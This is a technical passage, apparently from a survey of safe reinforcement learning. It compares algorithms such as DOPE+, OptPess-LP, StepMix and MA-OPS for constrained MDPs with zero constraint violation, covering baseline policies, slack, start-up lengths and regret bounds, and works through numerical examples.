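DOPE+, by Yu and colleagues, uses a simpler cap but otherwise follows DOPE's loop and also solves the extended program. It limits each entry of the optimistic reward table to $1+\sqrt{\ln(HSAK/\delta)}$. For the larger problem above, with $\delta=0.05$, this limit is 5.6, far below DOPE's uncapped bonus of 17 to 32. The program stays linear because the agent applies the cap to the table before solving. With this cap, the planned reward may fall below the best policy's in some episodes, but Yu and colleagues show that the total shortfall over all episodes is of no higher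 order than the rest of the regret.

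## The first episodes: relying on a known safe policy

The designer has to supply the baseline policy that OptPess-LP and DOPE run in their first episodes. Without a policy known to be safe, no method could guarantee zero violation from the start.

### What the agent has to know beforehand

Suppose the robot has two unlabelled buttons. One makes it go slowly, and the other makes it go so fast that it is certain to be damaged. The budget for expected cost is 0.2. Any policy for the first episode presses one of the buttons with probability at least one half, and there is no data yet to show whether that button is the fast one. If it is, the expected cost is at least 0.5. Every first policy is therefore unsafe under one of the two labellings.

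The usual assumption is that the agent knows both a policy $\pi_b$, whose expected cost $C_b$ is strictly below the budget $C$, and the value of $C_b$. Bura and colleagues call a known safe policy necessary for this problem and note that research on safe exploration in linear bandits makes a similar assumption. Such a policy often exists in practice. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) observes that many systems already run on a reasonable policy, which their designers hope to improve by reinforcement learning without making things worse in the meantime.

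The inequality has to be strict because the agent needs some of the budget for actions it has not tried. Yu and colleagues relate this strictness to Slater's condition, a standard requirement in constrained optimisation that some solution satisfies the inequality constraints strictly.

### Slack as room for exploration

The original robot knows that going slow has no cost, so its slack is the whole budget of 0.2. It knows nothing yet about going fast, but even if every fast trip causes damage, going fast with probability 0.2 keeps its expected cost within the budget. The robot can therefore explore safely from the first episode, making about one fast trip every five episodes. As it collects data, the upper end of its confidence interval for the probability of damage falls below 1, and it may go fast more often. After 100 fast trips with 34 cases of damage, it may go fast with probability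 up to 0.42.

If going slow also carried a known damage risk of 0.1, the slack would be 0.1. The robot could then go fast with probability $x$ only if $0.1(1-x)+x\le0.2$, which gives $x\le0.11$. If the risk of going slow were 0.2, the slack and $x$ would both be zero. The robot would then go slow forever, even if fast trips were harmless, because the constraint would never allow a first fast trip.

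The same reasoning works in any CMDP. No policy can cost more than $H$ per episode. Suppose the agent tosses a biased coin before the episode, runs an arbitrary untested policy with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise runs the baseline. Its expected cost is at most $(1-\alpha)C_b+\alpha H$, which is within the budget if

$$\alpha\le\frac{D}{H-C_b}.$$

For an example, take a small test problem that Bura and colleagues use. Three states form a circle, and at each of six steps the agent either moves on, at no cost, or stays where it is, at a cost of 1. The budget is 3 and the baseline's expected cost is 0.6, so the slack is 2.4. The formula gives $\alpha=2.4/5.4$, or 44 per cent. The agent could thus hand over almost every second episode to free exploration without a single observation. (The guarantee holds before the toss. Once the coin has come up for exploration, the expected cost of that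 episode may be as high as 6.)

### Why the general algorithms start with the baseline alone

OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+ don't use this option. They evaluate every policy, including the baseline, by a pessimistic cost estimate computed from data, and this estimate is very large at first.

In the three-state problem, with a million episodes and $\delta=0.05$, OptPess-LP adds a correction of 93.6 to the cost of any action that it has tried at most once at a given step. The budget for all six steps is 3, so at first every policy's estimated cost exceeds it. This includes the baseline, although the agent knows that the baseline's true cost is 0.6. OptPess-LP uses this value in the switching rule and the reward bonus, but not in estimating the baseline's cost.

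OptPess-LP runs the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost is below the midpoint between $C_b$ and $C$, which is 1.8 in the example. If the agent switched as soon as this cost fell to the budget of 3, the baseline might be the only policy whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. Below the midpoint, at least half of the slack $C - C_b$ is left for other policies. The agent repeats the test before every episode, so it goes back to the baseline if new data raise the baseline's pessimistic cost above the midpoint.

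DOPE and DOPE+ instead run the baseline for a number of episodes $K_0$ fixed in advance. The papers specify $K_0$ only up to constants and logarithms, so the designer must choose the actual number. If $K_0$ is too small, the extended linear program may have no solution in some later episodes. The agent is still safe if it runs the baseline in those episodes.

### What the start-up phase teaches the agent

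The agent can plan safely before the baseline has visited every state. Bura and colleagues point out that a baseline generally doesn't explore all states and actions, so an agent that waited for an accurate model of the whole environment might wait forever. For example, a robot that always goes slow learns nothing about fast trips.

The aim of the start-up phase is only to show from data that the baseline itself is safe. The baseline's pessimistic cost is a sum over state-action pairs, weighted by how often the baseline visits them. Pairs that it never visits have zero weight, so their huge corrections don't affect the sum. Once the corrections for the pairs it does visit are small enough, the baseline's pessimistic cost is strictly below the safety limit, and so are the pessimistic costs of policies close to it. Liu and colleagues note that there are infinitely many such policies.

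How close they must be depends on the corrections for untried actions. When OptPess-LP switches in the three-state problem, the baseline's pessimistic cost is just under 1.8, which leaves 1.2 of the budget. An untried action at the last step has a correction of 93.6, so the new policy can take it with a probability of about $1.2/93.6$, or 1.3 per cent, which is one visit in 78 episodes. The correction then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits. After 100 visits it is 9.4, which permits a probability of about 13 per cent. If the agent used all the spare budget on this one action, it would reach 100 visits in roughly 1,500 episodes. Exploration therefore speeds up once it begins, and the wait for the switch is the longer delay.

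### How long the start-up lasts

The bound on OptPess-LP's start-up comes from adding up the overestimates. In every start-up episode, the baseline's pessimistic cost is at least the midpoint, while its true cost is $C_b$, so the overestimate is at least $D/2$. Over $K'$ such episodes, the overestimates add up to at least $K'D/2$.

They cannot add up to much more than $\sqrt{K'}$, because each visit shrinks the correction for the next one. The correction for a pair with $n$ visits is about $HS/\sqrt n$, and the sum $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt n$ is less than $2\sqrt n$. At a given step, the total is largest if the baseline spreads its $K'$ visits evenly over all $SA$ pairs, which gives about $HS\sqrt{SAK'}$. Over $H$ steps, and leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms,

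$$K'D\;\lesssim\;H^2S\sqrt{SAK'},\qquad\text{so}\qquad K'\;\lesssim\;\frac{H^4S^3A}{D^2}.$$

The full proof has an extra term of order $H^4S^3A/D$, which is the larger of the two when the slack $D$ exceeds 1, so Liu and colleagues state the bound with $\min\{D^2,D\}$ in the denominator.

The same calculation with the smaller corrections of DOPE and DOPE+ gives their start-up lengths. DOPE's correction grows with $\sqrt S$ instead of $S$, so its start-up length has one less factor of $S$ after squaring. DOPE+ has $\sqrt H$ in place of $H$, which removes one factor of $H$. For the three-state problem, with $S=3$, $A=2$, $H=6$ and $D=2.4$, the formulas give the following start-up lengths.

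| Algorithm | Order of the start-up length | Episodes, without constants or logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | $H^4S^3A/\min\{D^2,D\}$ | 29,160 |
| DOPE | $H^4S^2A/D^2$ | 4,050 |
| DOPE+ | $H^3S^2A/D^2$ | 675 |

A cautious baseline shortens the start-up. If the baseline cost were 2.4 instead of 0.6, the slack would fall to 0.6 and DOPE's figure would rise sixteenfold to 64,800. But a cautious baseline usually earns less reward, so each start-up episode falls further short of the best safe policy.

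### The lengths with the constants put back

The orders of magnitude are useful for comparing growth rates but are little help in predicting how long an actual run would take. For OptPess-LP, with $K$ equal to one million and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm $Z$ in the radius $\beta=\sqrt{Z/n}$ is 24.3. Each of the six steps adds $(1+HS)\beta=19\beta$ to the baseline's estimated cost. If the estimates are otherwise accurate, the baseline passes the midpoint test when $0.6+6\times19\beta$ falls below 1.8. This requires $\beta$ to be below 0.0105, which takes about 219,000 visits to each pair on the baseline's path.

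The algorithm counts visits separately for each step, so an episode raises any count by at most one. A baseline that always visits the same pairs needs 219,000 episodes, more than a fifth of the run, and one that splits its visits equally between two pairs at each step needs 438,000. Bura and colleagues, who implemented OptPess-LP, report that it falls back on the baseline for long stretches.

DOPE's start-up argument requires the baseline's total overestimate to fall below the slack of 2.4, or 0.4 per step. With the radii printed in the paper and the same $K$ and $\delta$, this takes about 7,300 visits per pair if each action always leads to the same next state, as in the three-state problem. It would take about 61,000 if all three next states were equally likely, because the Bernstein radii are wider when the next state is random.

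DOPE+ has the shortest start-up in the table, but with its printed constants its start-up is by far the longest. The cause is again the term with $\eta$ in its correction, which would need about 3.8 billion visits per pair to fall to the required size, so the baseline would never pass in a run of a million episodes. The figure of 675 therefore describes only how the start-up grows with the size of the problem.

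### When the baseline's cost is unknown

A designer may trust an existing policy without knowing its exact expected cost. OptPess-LP needs only an upper bound on $C_b$ that is below the budget. The slack is then smaller, which lengthens the start-up and raises the reward bonus but doesn't affect safety.

Liu and colleagues also describe how the agent can find such a bound itself. It runs the baseline repeatedly and computes the average total cost $m_k$ after $k$ episodes, along with a confidence radius $t_k$. It stops as soon as

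$$C-m_k\ge3t_k$$

and uses $m_k+t_k$ in place of $C_b$. If the confidence interval holds, $m_k-t_k$ is at most $C_b$. By the stopping rule, $m_k+3t_k$ is at most $C$. The average of these two quantities is $m_k+t_k$, so the bound is at most the midpoint between $C_b$ and $C$. The agent loses no more than half of the slack, and its regret bound keeps the same order.

The radius in the paper, $\sqrt{\ln(2K/\delta)/(kH)}$, is too small for this purpose. In the three-state problem, with six steps and a million episodes, it equals $1.71/\sqrt k$. Consider a baseline that costs 6 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the others. Its expected cost is 0.6, and its average cost over $k$ episodes has a standard deviation of $1.8/\sqrt k$. The radius is smaller than this standard deviation, so the average will often differ from the expected cost by more than the radius.

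For totals between 0 and $H$, Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius of $H\sqrt{\ln(2K/\delta)/(2k)}$. With this correction, the agent stops after at most about 875 episodes instead of about 9. The method still works, and the extra episodes are few compared with the 219,000 that OptPess-LP needs afterwards.

The agent is safe throughout the estimation because it runs only the baseline, but this requires knowing in advance that the baseline is safe. If the baseline's cost equals the budget, the stopping rule will probably never apply, and the agent will run the baseline to the end.

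### A safe policy from partial knowledge of the environment

AlwaysSafe (Simão et al., 2021) requires knowledge about the environment instead of a known safe policy. It applies to factored CMDPs, in which several variables describe the state and only some of them matter for safety. The agent knows an abstraction that covers the safety-relevant part of the environment, and it can compute a safe policy from it before it has any data.

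The three-state problem has this structure. Staying has cost 1 in every state and moving on has cost 0, so a policy's expected cost is the expected number of times it stays. An agent that knows this can stay with probability one half at each step and have an expected cost of exactly 3, regardless of which states it reaches. It still has to learn the rest of the environment to find out where staying earns the most reward.

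According to Bura and colleagues, AlwaysSafe combines the optimistic model of OptCMDP with a heuristic tightening of the constraint. It never violates the constraint, but it has no regret bound, so its policies aren't guaranteed to approach the best safe one. It also doesn't help when the unknown part of the environment determines the cost, as with the robot's damage probability. In that case, a designer has to find a safe policy another way.

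### Mixing with the baseline under a floor on reward

StepMix, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, addresses a special case in which safety and reward are the same quantity. There is no separate cost. Instead, the expected reward must stay above a floor $\gamma$ in every episode:

$$\Pr\big(V_r^{\pi_k}\ge\gamma\ \text{ for all }k=1,\dots,K\big)\ge1-\delta.$$

If the cost is the missed reward $1-r$, this becomes an ordinary CMDP with a budget of $H-\gamma$. The slack is then $D=V_r^{\pi_b}-\gamma$, the amount by which the baseline's expected reward exceeds the floor. The agent knows the baseline policy but need not know its expected reward.

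Earlier work on this problem, called conservative exploration, applied the floor to the total reward over all episodes. An agent could run the baseline until it had built up a surplus above the floor, then use that surplus to offset losses from risky experiments. A floor for every episode prevents this, just as requiring zero violation prevents safe episodes from offsetting unsafe ones, which cumulative violation allows. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk, which should not be damaged in any attempt.

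Before each episode, StepMix does the following.

1. It computes upper and lower bounds on the action values by backward induction and forms an optimistic policy, which takes the action with the highest upper bound in each state.
2. It builds $H+1$ candidate policies. Candidate $j$ follows the baseline for the first $j$ steps and the optimistic policy for the rest, so candidate 0 is fully optimistic and candidate $H$ is the baseline.
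3. It computes a lower bound on the expected reward of each candidate.
4. If no candidate's lower bound reaches the floor, it runs the baseline.
5. If candidate 0 reaches the floor, it runs the optimistic policy. Otherwise it runs a mixture of two candidates, which averages their action probabilities in every state.

With six steps, there are seven candidates. The later the agent leaves the baseline, the fewer steps remain in which the optimistic policy can do badly. Backward induction is enough here, so the agent doesn't have to solve a linear program. A variant called EpsMix uses randomisation instead of the step-by-step mixture and has the same guarantees.

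StepMix also starts with the baseline alone, because all its lower bounds are zero until it has enough data. But the floor eventually stops restricting the agent. The best policy earns at least as much as the baseline, so it exceeds the floor by at least the slack, and the optimistic policy passes the test once the agent's estimates are good enough. In a general CMDP, however, the pessimistic cost usually excludes the best safe policy no matter how much data the agent has.

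In StepMix's regret bound, the floor adds a term of order $H^3SA\Delta/D^2$, where $\Delta$ is the reward that the baseline loses per episode compared with the best policy. This is about the loss from running the baseline for $H^3SA/D^2$ episodes. For the three-state problem with a slack of $D = 2.4$, that is 225 episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. In the bounds for OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+, the slack also divides the part that grows with $\sqrt K$.

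Li and colleagues also consider an agent that doesn't know a safe policy and has only a dataset collected by one, such as the records of an existing controller. The agent extracts an approximately safe baseline from the data, then runs StepMix or EpsMix with it. Similar guarantees hold if the dataset is large enough.

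## How much reward safety costs: regret bounds and sample sizes

An agent that never exceeds its budget loses reward while it runs only the baseline and whenever it rejects a rewarding policy that it cannot yet prove safe. A regret bound limits the total loss. Dividing it by the number of episodes bounds the average loss per episode, which shows how long the agent has to learn before it has a good policy. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful for comparing methods but not for predicting the length of an actual run.

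### Four parts of the regret

Yu and colleagues split the regret of DOPE+ into four sums by adding and subtracting planned rewards. As before, $\bar r$ is the optimistic reward, $P_k$ is the model that the agent chose together with its policy $\pi_k$, and $K_0$ is the length of the start-up phase:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\;&\underbrace{\sum_{k\le K_0}\big(V_r^{\pi^*}(P)-V_r^{\pi_b}(P)\big)}_{\text{baseline}}
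+\underbrace{\sum_{k>K_0}\big(V_r^{\pi^*}(P)-V_{\bar r}^{\pi_k}(P_k)\big)}_{\text{exclusion}}\\
&+\underbrace{\sum_{k>K_0}\big(V_{\bar r}^{\pi_k}(P_k)-V_{\bar r}^{\pi_k}(P)\big)}_{\text{model}}
+\underbrace{\sum_{k>K_0}\big(V_{\bar r}^{\pi_k}(P)-V_r^{\pi_k}(P)\big)}_{\text{bonus}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The baseline part is the reward lost during start-up. The exclusion part is positive if the pessimistic constraint rules out the best policy and the reward bonus is too small to offset this. The model part is the change in planned reward when the true transition probabilities replace the favourable ones. The bonus part is the difference between the optimistic and the true reward of the policies the agent runs.

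The robot that chooses between going slow and going fast shows how the parts combine in one episode. After 100 fast trips, DOPE goes fast with probability 0.268 and earns 0.414, which is 0.186 less than the best safe policy's 0.6. DOPE's bonus of 5.43 per fast trip raises the planned reward to 1.867, so the exclusion part is $0.6-1.867=-1.267$. The bonus part is 1.453, and the model part is zero because the robot earns its reward before the uncertain transition. The three parts sum to the shortfall of 0.186.

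The regret proof uses only the fact that the exclusion part is at most zero, so it replaces $-1.267$ with zero and keeps the 1.453. The resulting bound for this episode is almost eight times the actual loss.

The start-up phase of DOPE+, when the agent runs the baseline policy, lasts on the order of $H^3S^2A/D^2$ episodes. Each episode adds at most $H$ to the regret, so this phase contributes at most order $H^4S^2A/D^2$, however long the agent goes on learning.

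By the mixture argument, the exclusion part is never positive for DOPE. DOPE+ caps rewards, so its exclusion part can be positive, but the total is at most of the same order as the bound on the bonus part. The remaining step is to sum the bonuses and the model errors.

### Why the total grows like √K

The count of visits that bounds the start-up length also bounds the bonuses, because each bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits. In the worst case, the agent spreads its $K$ visits at a given step evenly over all $SA$ pairs, and the total is about

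$$SA\cdot 2\sqrt{\frac{K}{SA}}=2\sqrt{SAK}.$$

With six state-action pairs, the total for one step, $2\sqrt{SAK}$, is about 490 after 10,000 episodes and about 4,900 after a million, so the average per episode falls from 0.049 to 0.0049. Summing over all $H$ steps gives $2H\sqrt{SAK}$.

The count uses actual visits, whereas the regret contains each policy's expected bonus. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, bound the difference with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to sums in which each term may depend on the past, as long as its expected value given the past is zero. The difference also grows no faster than $\sqrt K$.

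The main term of DOPE+'s correction is $\sqrt{HS/n}$, so the corrections add up to $\sqrt{HS}\cdot H\sqrt{SAK}=H^{1.5}S\sqrt{AK}$. The reward bonus is the correction times $H/D$, so the bonus part adds up to $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/D$. The model part has no factor $H/D$, because the cap keeps each optimistic reward near 1, up to a logarithmic factor.

The same calculation explains the other terms in DOPE+'s correction, two of which contain the number of episodes $K$. The term $4S\sqrt{HA/K}$ is the same at every visit, so over $HK$ visits it adds up to $4H^{1.5}S\sqrt{AK}$. The term with $\sqrt{HK/A}$ shrinks like $1/n$. Since $1+1/2+\dots+1/N$ grows like the logarithm of $N$, this term adds up to about $\sqrt{HK/A}$ for each of the $HSA$ combinations of step, state and action, which again gives a total of about $H^{1.5}S\sqrt{AK}$. The term with $\eta$ also shrinks like $1/n$, but $\eta$ grows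 like $H^2S^2$ and not with $K$. Its total is of order $H^3S^3A$, which becomes $H^4S^3A/D$ after multiplication by $H/D$.

### The bounds side by side

OptPess-LP and DOPE have larger corrections, $HS/\sqrt n$ and $H\sqrt{S/n}$, and the same multiplication gives their bounds. The last column gives the values of the leading terms for the three-state problem with $S=3$, $A=2$, $H=6$ and $D=2.4$, after a million episodes.

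| Algorithm | Leading term of the regret bound | Strong violation | Three-state problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | up to order $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | 153,000 |
| OptPess-LP | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/D$ | 0 | 661,000 |
| DOPE | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/D$ | 0 | 382,000 |
| DOPE+ | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/D$ | 0 | 156,000 |

Papers give different regret bounds for OptCMDP. The table follows Yu and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues quote $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt S$. Efroni and colleagues state their bound in terms of the number of transitions with non-zero probability. Liu and colleagues replace that number with $S^2A$, which counts the transitions from all state-action pairs together. But a single pair has at most $S$ possible next states, and with that limit the visit count above gives the smaller power of $S$.

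OptCMDP's bound doesn't depend on the slack $D$, because the algorithm doesn't have to prove that a policy is safe before running it. The bound for DOPE+ is still nearly the same in the example, and it is smaller whenever $D$ exceeds $\sqrt H$. This doesn't show that safety adds no regret, because DOPE+ gains a factor of $\sqrt H$ from the total-variance argument, which a method that tolerates violations can also use.

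No policy can lose more than $H$ per episode, so a regret bound above $HK$ over $K$ episodes is uninformative. The leading term for DOPE+ falls below $HK$ only after $H^3S^2A/D^2$ episodes, which is also the order of its start-up length. For the three-state problem, the formula gives 675 episodes.

The full bound for DOPE+ has a second term that does not grow with $K$:

$$\frac{H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}}{D}+\frac{H^5S^3A}{D^2}.$$

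For the three-state problem, this bound is $156\sqrt K+72{,}900$. The constant term is larger than the $\sqrt K$ term until about 219,000 episodes, and the sum exceeds the trivial bound of $6K$ for the first 15,400 episodes. In general, the two terms are equal at $K=H^5S^4A/D^2$, so the constant term stays larger for longer when there are more states.

The theorem states a somewhat looser bound than its proof gives. The largest constant term among the separate bounds for the four parts is $H^4S^3A/D$, or 29,160 in the example. With this value, the terms would be equal at about 35,000 episodes. Both this episode count and the theorem's are optimistic for the algorithm as printed, because its large constants would keep it on the baseline policy for all million episodes.

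### The gap to the unconstrained lower bound

A lower bound is the minimum regret that every algorithm must have on at least some problem. For learning without a cost limit, earlier researchers proved a lower bound of order $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$. It also applies to CMDPs, because giving every action a cost of zero turns any unconstrained problem into a constrained one. In the three-state example, the formula gives 36,000, compared with 156,000 for DOPE+.

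The ratio of the two formulas is $H\sqrt S/D$, here 4.3. The factor $H/D$, unlike $\sqrt S$, comes from the cost limit, through the bonus that makes up for pessimism. If the slack $D$ is a fixed share of the horizon $H$, this factor is constant, and the bound for DOPE+ grows with $H$ at the same rate as the lower bound.

The factor $\sqrt S$ comes from how the proof bounds errors in the transition model. For a fixed table of future values, the estimate of the expected value after an action is a single average, and its error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ regardless of the number of states. But the agent computes its future values from the same data as its transition estimates, so the proof bounds the error for all possible tables at once. The worst error across these tables can be larger by a factor of about $\sqrt S$.

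Unconstrained methods avoid this factor. Liu, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, explain that one of the standard arguments fails under a cost limit because it relies on the optimal policy being at least as good as any other from every later step onwards. Haviv's example showed that this need not hold when there is a cost limit.

The lower bound cannot show whether the factor $H/D$ is necessary, because it comes from a problem in which nothing has a cost. Every policy in that problem is safe, so an algorithm can ignore the limit, and its regret then does not depend on the slack. To show that a small slack makes learning harder, a proof needs a problem in which the limit rules out some policies.

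### Lower bounds that involve the slack

Zuo and Stradi construct such problems. They distinguish the baseline's slack $D$ from the largest slack that any policy can achieve, written $\zeta$ here, which may be much greater. They prove that an algorithm with zero violation must have regret of order at least

$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\zeta}+\frac{1}{D\zeta}$$

on some problem with these two slacks.

The term $\sqrt K/\zeta$ comes from a problem with one state, one step and a budget of 0.5. The baseline action and a cautious action both earn 0.5, with expected costs of $0.5-D$ and $0.5-\zeta$ respectively. A bold action earns 1, and its expected cost is either 0.5 or $0.5+1/(8\sqrt K)$. With $K=10{,}000$ episodes, these two possible costs differ by 0.00125. Each observed cost of the bold action is 0 or 1, so the average over 10,000 trials has a standard deviation of 0.005, and the agent cannot reliably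 tell the two cases apart.

The agent must therefore allow for the bold action being slightly too costly. For $\zeta=0.1$, it must take one of the other actions at least 1.2 per cent of the time to stay safe, losing 0.5 each time. Over 10,000 episodes the loss is about 62. If the bold action costs exactly 0.5, the agent could have taken it every time, so all of this loss is regret. Halving $\zeta$ doubles the loss, because the agent must take the other actions twice as often to offset the same possible excess cost.

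The term $1/(D\zeta)$ comes from a case with two rewarding actions. One costs $\zeta$ less than the budget and the other exceeds the budget by more than $\zeta$, but the agent does not initially know which is which. A policy that is safe either way can give the two actions a combined probability of only about $D/\zeta$. The agent needs roughly $1/\zeta^2$ observations to tell them apart, which takes about $1/(D\zeta)$ episodes, or on the order of 1,000 for $D=0.01$ and $\zeta=0.1$. It spends most of them on the poorly rewarded baseline.

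Both constructions use fixed rewards, so the result applies to the setting of OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+. But it does not determine the right power of $H$, because every episode has only one step. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) also proves that the regret of any safe algorithm must depend on a safety gap when limits apply at every step.

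Tolerating a few violations does not necessarily remove the dependence on slack. For problems with changing rewards, Zuo and Stradi cite an earlier lower bound of order $\sqrt K/\zeta$ that applies to every algorithm whose strong violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$. The bound for OptCMDP has no $1/\zeta$ factor, but its guarantee allows strong violation of order $\sqrt K$.

### Finding a better baseline first

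Some dependence on slack is therefore unavoidable, but the leading term has to depend only on $\zeta$. A baseline whose cost is close to the budget need not slow the agent down permanently if a much safer policy exists. MA-OPS, Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, therefore searches for a safer baseline before maximising reward.

1. It finds the policy with the greatest slack under the most favourable costs and transition probabilities that fit the data. That slack is an upper bound on $\zeta$.
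2. It computes the highest expected cost this policy could have under any model in the confidence set, which gives a lower bound on the policy's own slack.
3. If the given baseline's slack is at least half the upper bound on $\zeta$, it keeps the baseline. If the new policy's guaranteed slack is at least half of it, the new policy becomes the baseline.
4. Otherwise it tosses a biased coin before each episode and runs either the new policy or the old baseline, with probabilities that keep the expected cost within the budget even in the worst case. After an episode with the new policy, it updates its estimates and starts again.

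The search takes on the order of $H^4S^2A/(D\zeta)$ episodes, all of them safe. MA-OPS then minimises regret from the new baseline, whose slack is at least $\zeta/2$. The coin lets it try new policies from the first episode, so it has no start-up phase limited to the baseline.

In the notation of the table, its regret bound is

$$\frac{H^3S\sqrt{AK}}{\zeta}+\frac{H^5S^3A}{D\zeta}.$$

The leading term has an extra factor of $\sqrt H$ compared with DOPE+ but replaces $D$ by $\zeta$, so it is smaller if $\zeta/D$ exceeds $\sqrt H$. In the three-state problem, always moving on has no cost, so $\zeta$ equals the whole budget of 3. The table gives the leading terms after a million episodes for two baselines.

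| Baseline's expected cost | Slack $D$ | DOPE+ | MA-OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 156,000 | 305,000 |
| 2.4 | 0.6 | 624,000 | 305,000 |

Neither bound is smaller in every problem. MA-OPS also handles rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes, which is harder than learning fixed rewards, so the more general setting may explain part of its extra factor.

### From regret to the number of episodes

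A designer may care less about the reward lost during learning than about the policy available at the end. A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's. A regret bound can be used to calculate how many episodes are enough to get such a policy. Suppose that after $K$ episodes, the agent picks one of its $K$ policies uniformly at random and runs it for a whole episode. The expected reward is the average of the $K$ policies' expected rewards, which is $\mathrm{Reg}(K)/K$ below the best safe policy's, so $K$ is large enough once the bound guarantees $\mathrm{Reg}(K)/K \le \varepsilon$.

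For DOPE+, the leading term gives

$$\frac{H^{2.5}S\sqrt A}{D\sqrt K}\le\varepsilon\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad K\ge\frac{H^5S^2A}{D^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Halving the permitted shortfall requires four times as many episodes. In the three-state problem, where an episode can earn at most 6, a shortfall of 0.3 requires 270,000 episodes by this formula. Including the constant term of the regret bound raises the figure to about 668,000. The leading term determines the number of episodes only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/S$, which is one third here.

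Every policy in the lottery is safe because DOPE+ runs only safe policies. This is a stronger property than the lottery being safe as a whole. Suppose the budget is 3 and, in a different lottery, half of the policies have an expected cost of 4 and the other half have an expected cost of 2. That lottery's expected cost is 3, which is within budget, but a designer who draws one policy and keeps it has an even chance of deploying an unsafe one.

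### Strict and relaxed feasibility

Liu, Li and Yang bound the number of episodes needed to learn an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy in two settings. Strict feasibility requires the returned policy to stay within the budget, while relaxed feasibility lets it exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$. They assume that the agent knows the rewards and costs of individual actions and must learn only the transition probabilities, but state that the results extend to unknown rewards and costs. Their algorithm also takes the largest slack $\zeta$ as an input.

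Learning under relaxed feasibility, which permits a small violation of the cost limit, takes on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. This matches the lower bound for learning without a cost limit, so the limit adds almost no episodes. Strict feasibility takes on the order of $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes, which is more by a factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$.

The extra factor arises from a safety margin. To make sure that the returned policy is safe, the algorithm plans with a budget of $C-\Delta$ instead of $C$. This lowers the best achievable reward by at most $H\Delta/\zeta$, because a lottery that gives the policy with the greatest slack a weight of $\Delta/\zeta$, and the best safe policy the rest, saves $\Delta$ in cost and loses at most that much reward. To keep the loss below $\varepsilon/2$, the margin can be at most

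$$\Delta=\frac{\zeta\varepsilon}{2H}.$$

The agent must then estimate expected costs to within about $\Delta$ rather than $\varepsilon$. Replacing $\varepsilon$ by $\Delta$ in $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ gives $4SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, which is the strict rate up to a constant.

The returned policy randomly selects one of the policies that the agent ran. It is safe because the total cost over all episodes is within the total budget, but low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones in that total. Individual policies may therefore exceed the per-episode budget, both during learning and when they are selected later.

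The guarantees from 2020 were relaxed. Dividing OptCMDP's regret and violation bounds by $K$ gives a sample size on the order of $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints*, also from 2020, bounded the number of episodes directly. Its bound is linear in $S$ and $A$ but grows with the square of the largest number of next states an action can have. If an action can lead to every state, the bound grows like $S^3$, whereas the relaxed bound of Liu, Li and Yang grows like $S$.

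The table gives the orders for the three-state problem with $\varepsilon=0.3$, using leading terms only.

| Method | Order of the number of episodes | Three-state problem | Returned lottery safe? | Every policy in learning safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | 259,200 | Up to an excess of $\varepsilon$ | No |
| Liu, Li and Yang, relaxed | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 14,400 | Up to an excess of $\varepsilon$ | No |
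| Liu, Li and Yang, strict | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | 57,600 | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| DOPE+ | $H^5S^2A/(D^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 270,000 | Yes | Yes |

DOPE+ needs $S\zeta^2/D^2$ times as many episodes as the strict method, or 4.7 times as many in the example. Safety during learning accounts for only part of this increase. The factor $S$ comes from the proof technique that puts $\sqrt S$ into the regret bound, and a more refined proof or algorithm might remove it. The factor $\zeta^2/D^2$ arises because DOPE+ relies on the original baseline throughout.

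The strict rate also has a matching lower bound, which Liu, Li and Yang translate to episodes from earlier work on discounted problems without a fixed horizon. In that work, the agent has a generative model, a simulator that can sample the outcome of any action in any state. The bound also applies to agents without a simulator, because an agent with one can imitate an agent that learns from ordinary episodes. Either agent therefore needs on the order of $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes' worth of data to return a safe and $\varepsilon$-optimal policy.

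This has a consequence for regret. An algorithm with zero violation and regret $\mathrm{Reg}(K)$ returns a safe lottery with a shortfall of $\mathrm{Reg}(K)/K$. If the translated bound holds, running the conversion backwards shows that the regret must be of order at least

$$\frac{H^{2.5}\sqrt{SAK}}{\zeta}$$

on some problems. This exceeds the unconstrained lower bound by a factor of $H/\zeta$, which is 2 in the three-state example. The gap between DOPE+ and the lower bound then shrinks from $H\sqrt S/D$ to $\sqrt S\,\zeta/D$, or from 4.3 to about 2.2.

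## When no safe policy is known: multipliers and shrinking safety margins

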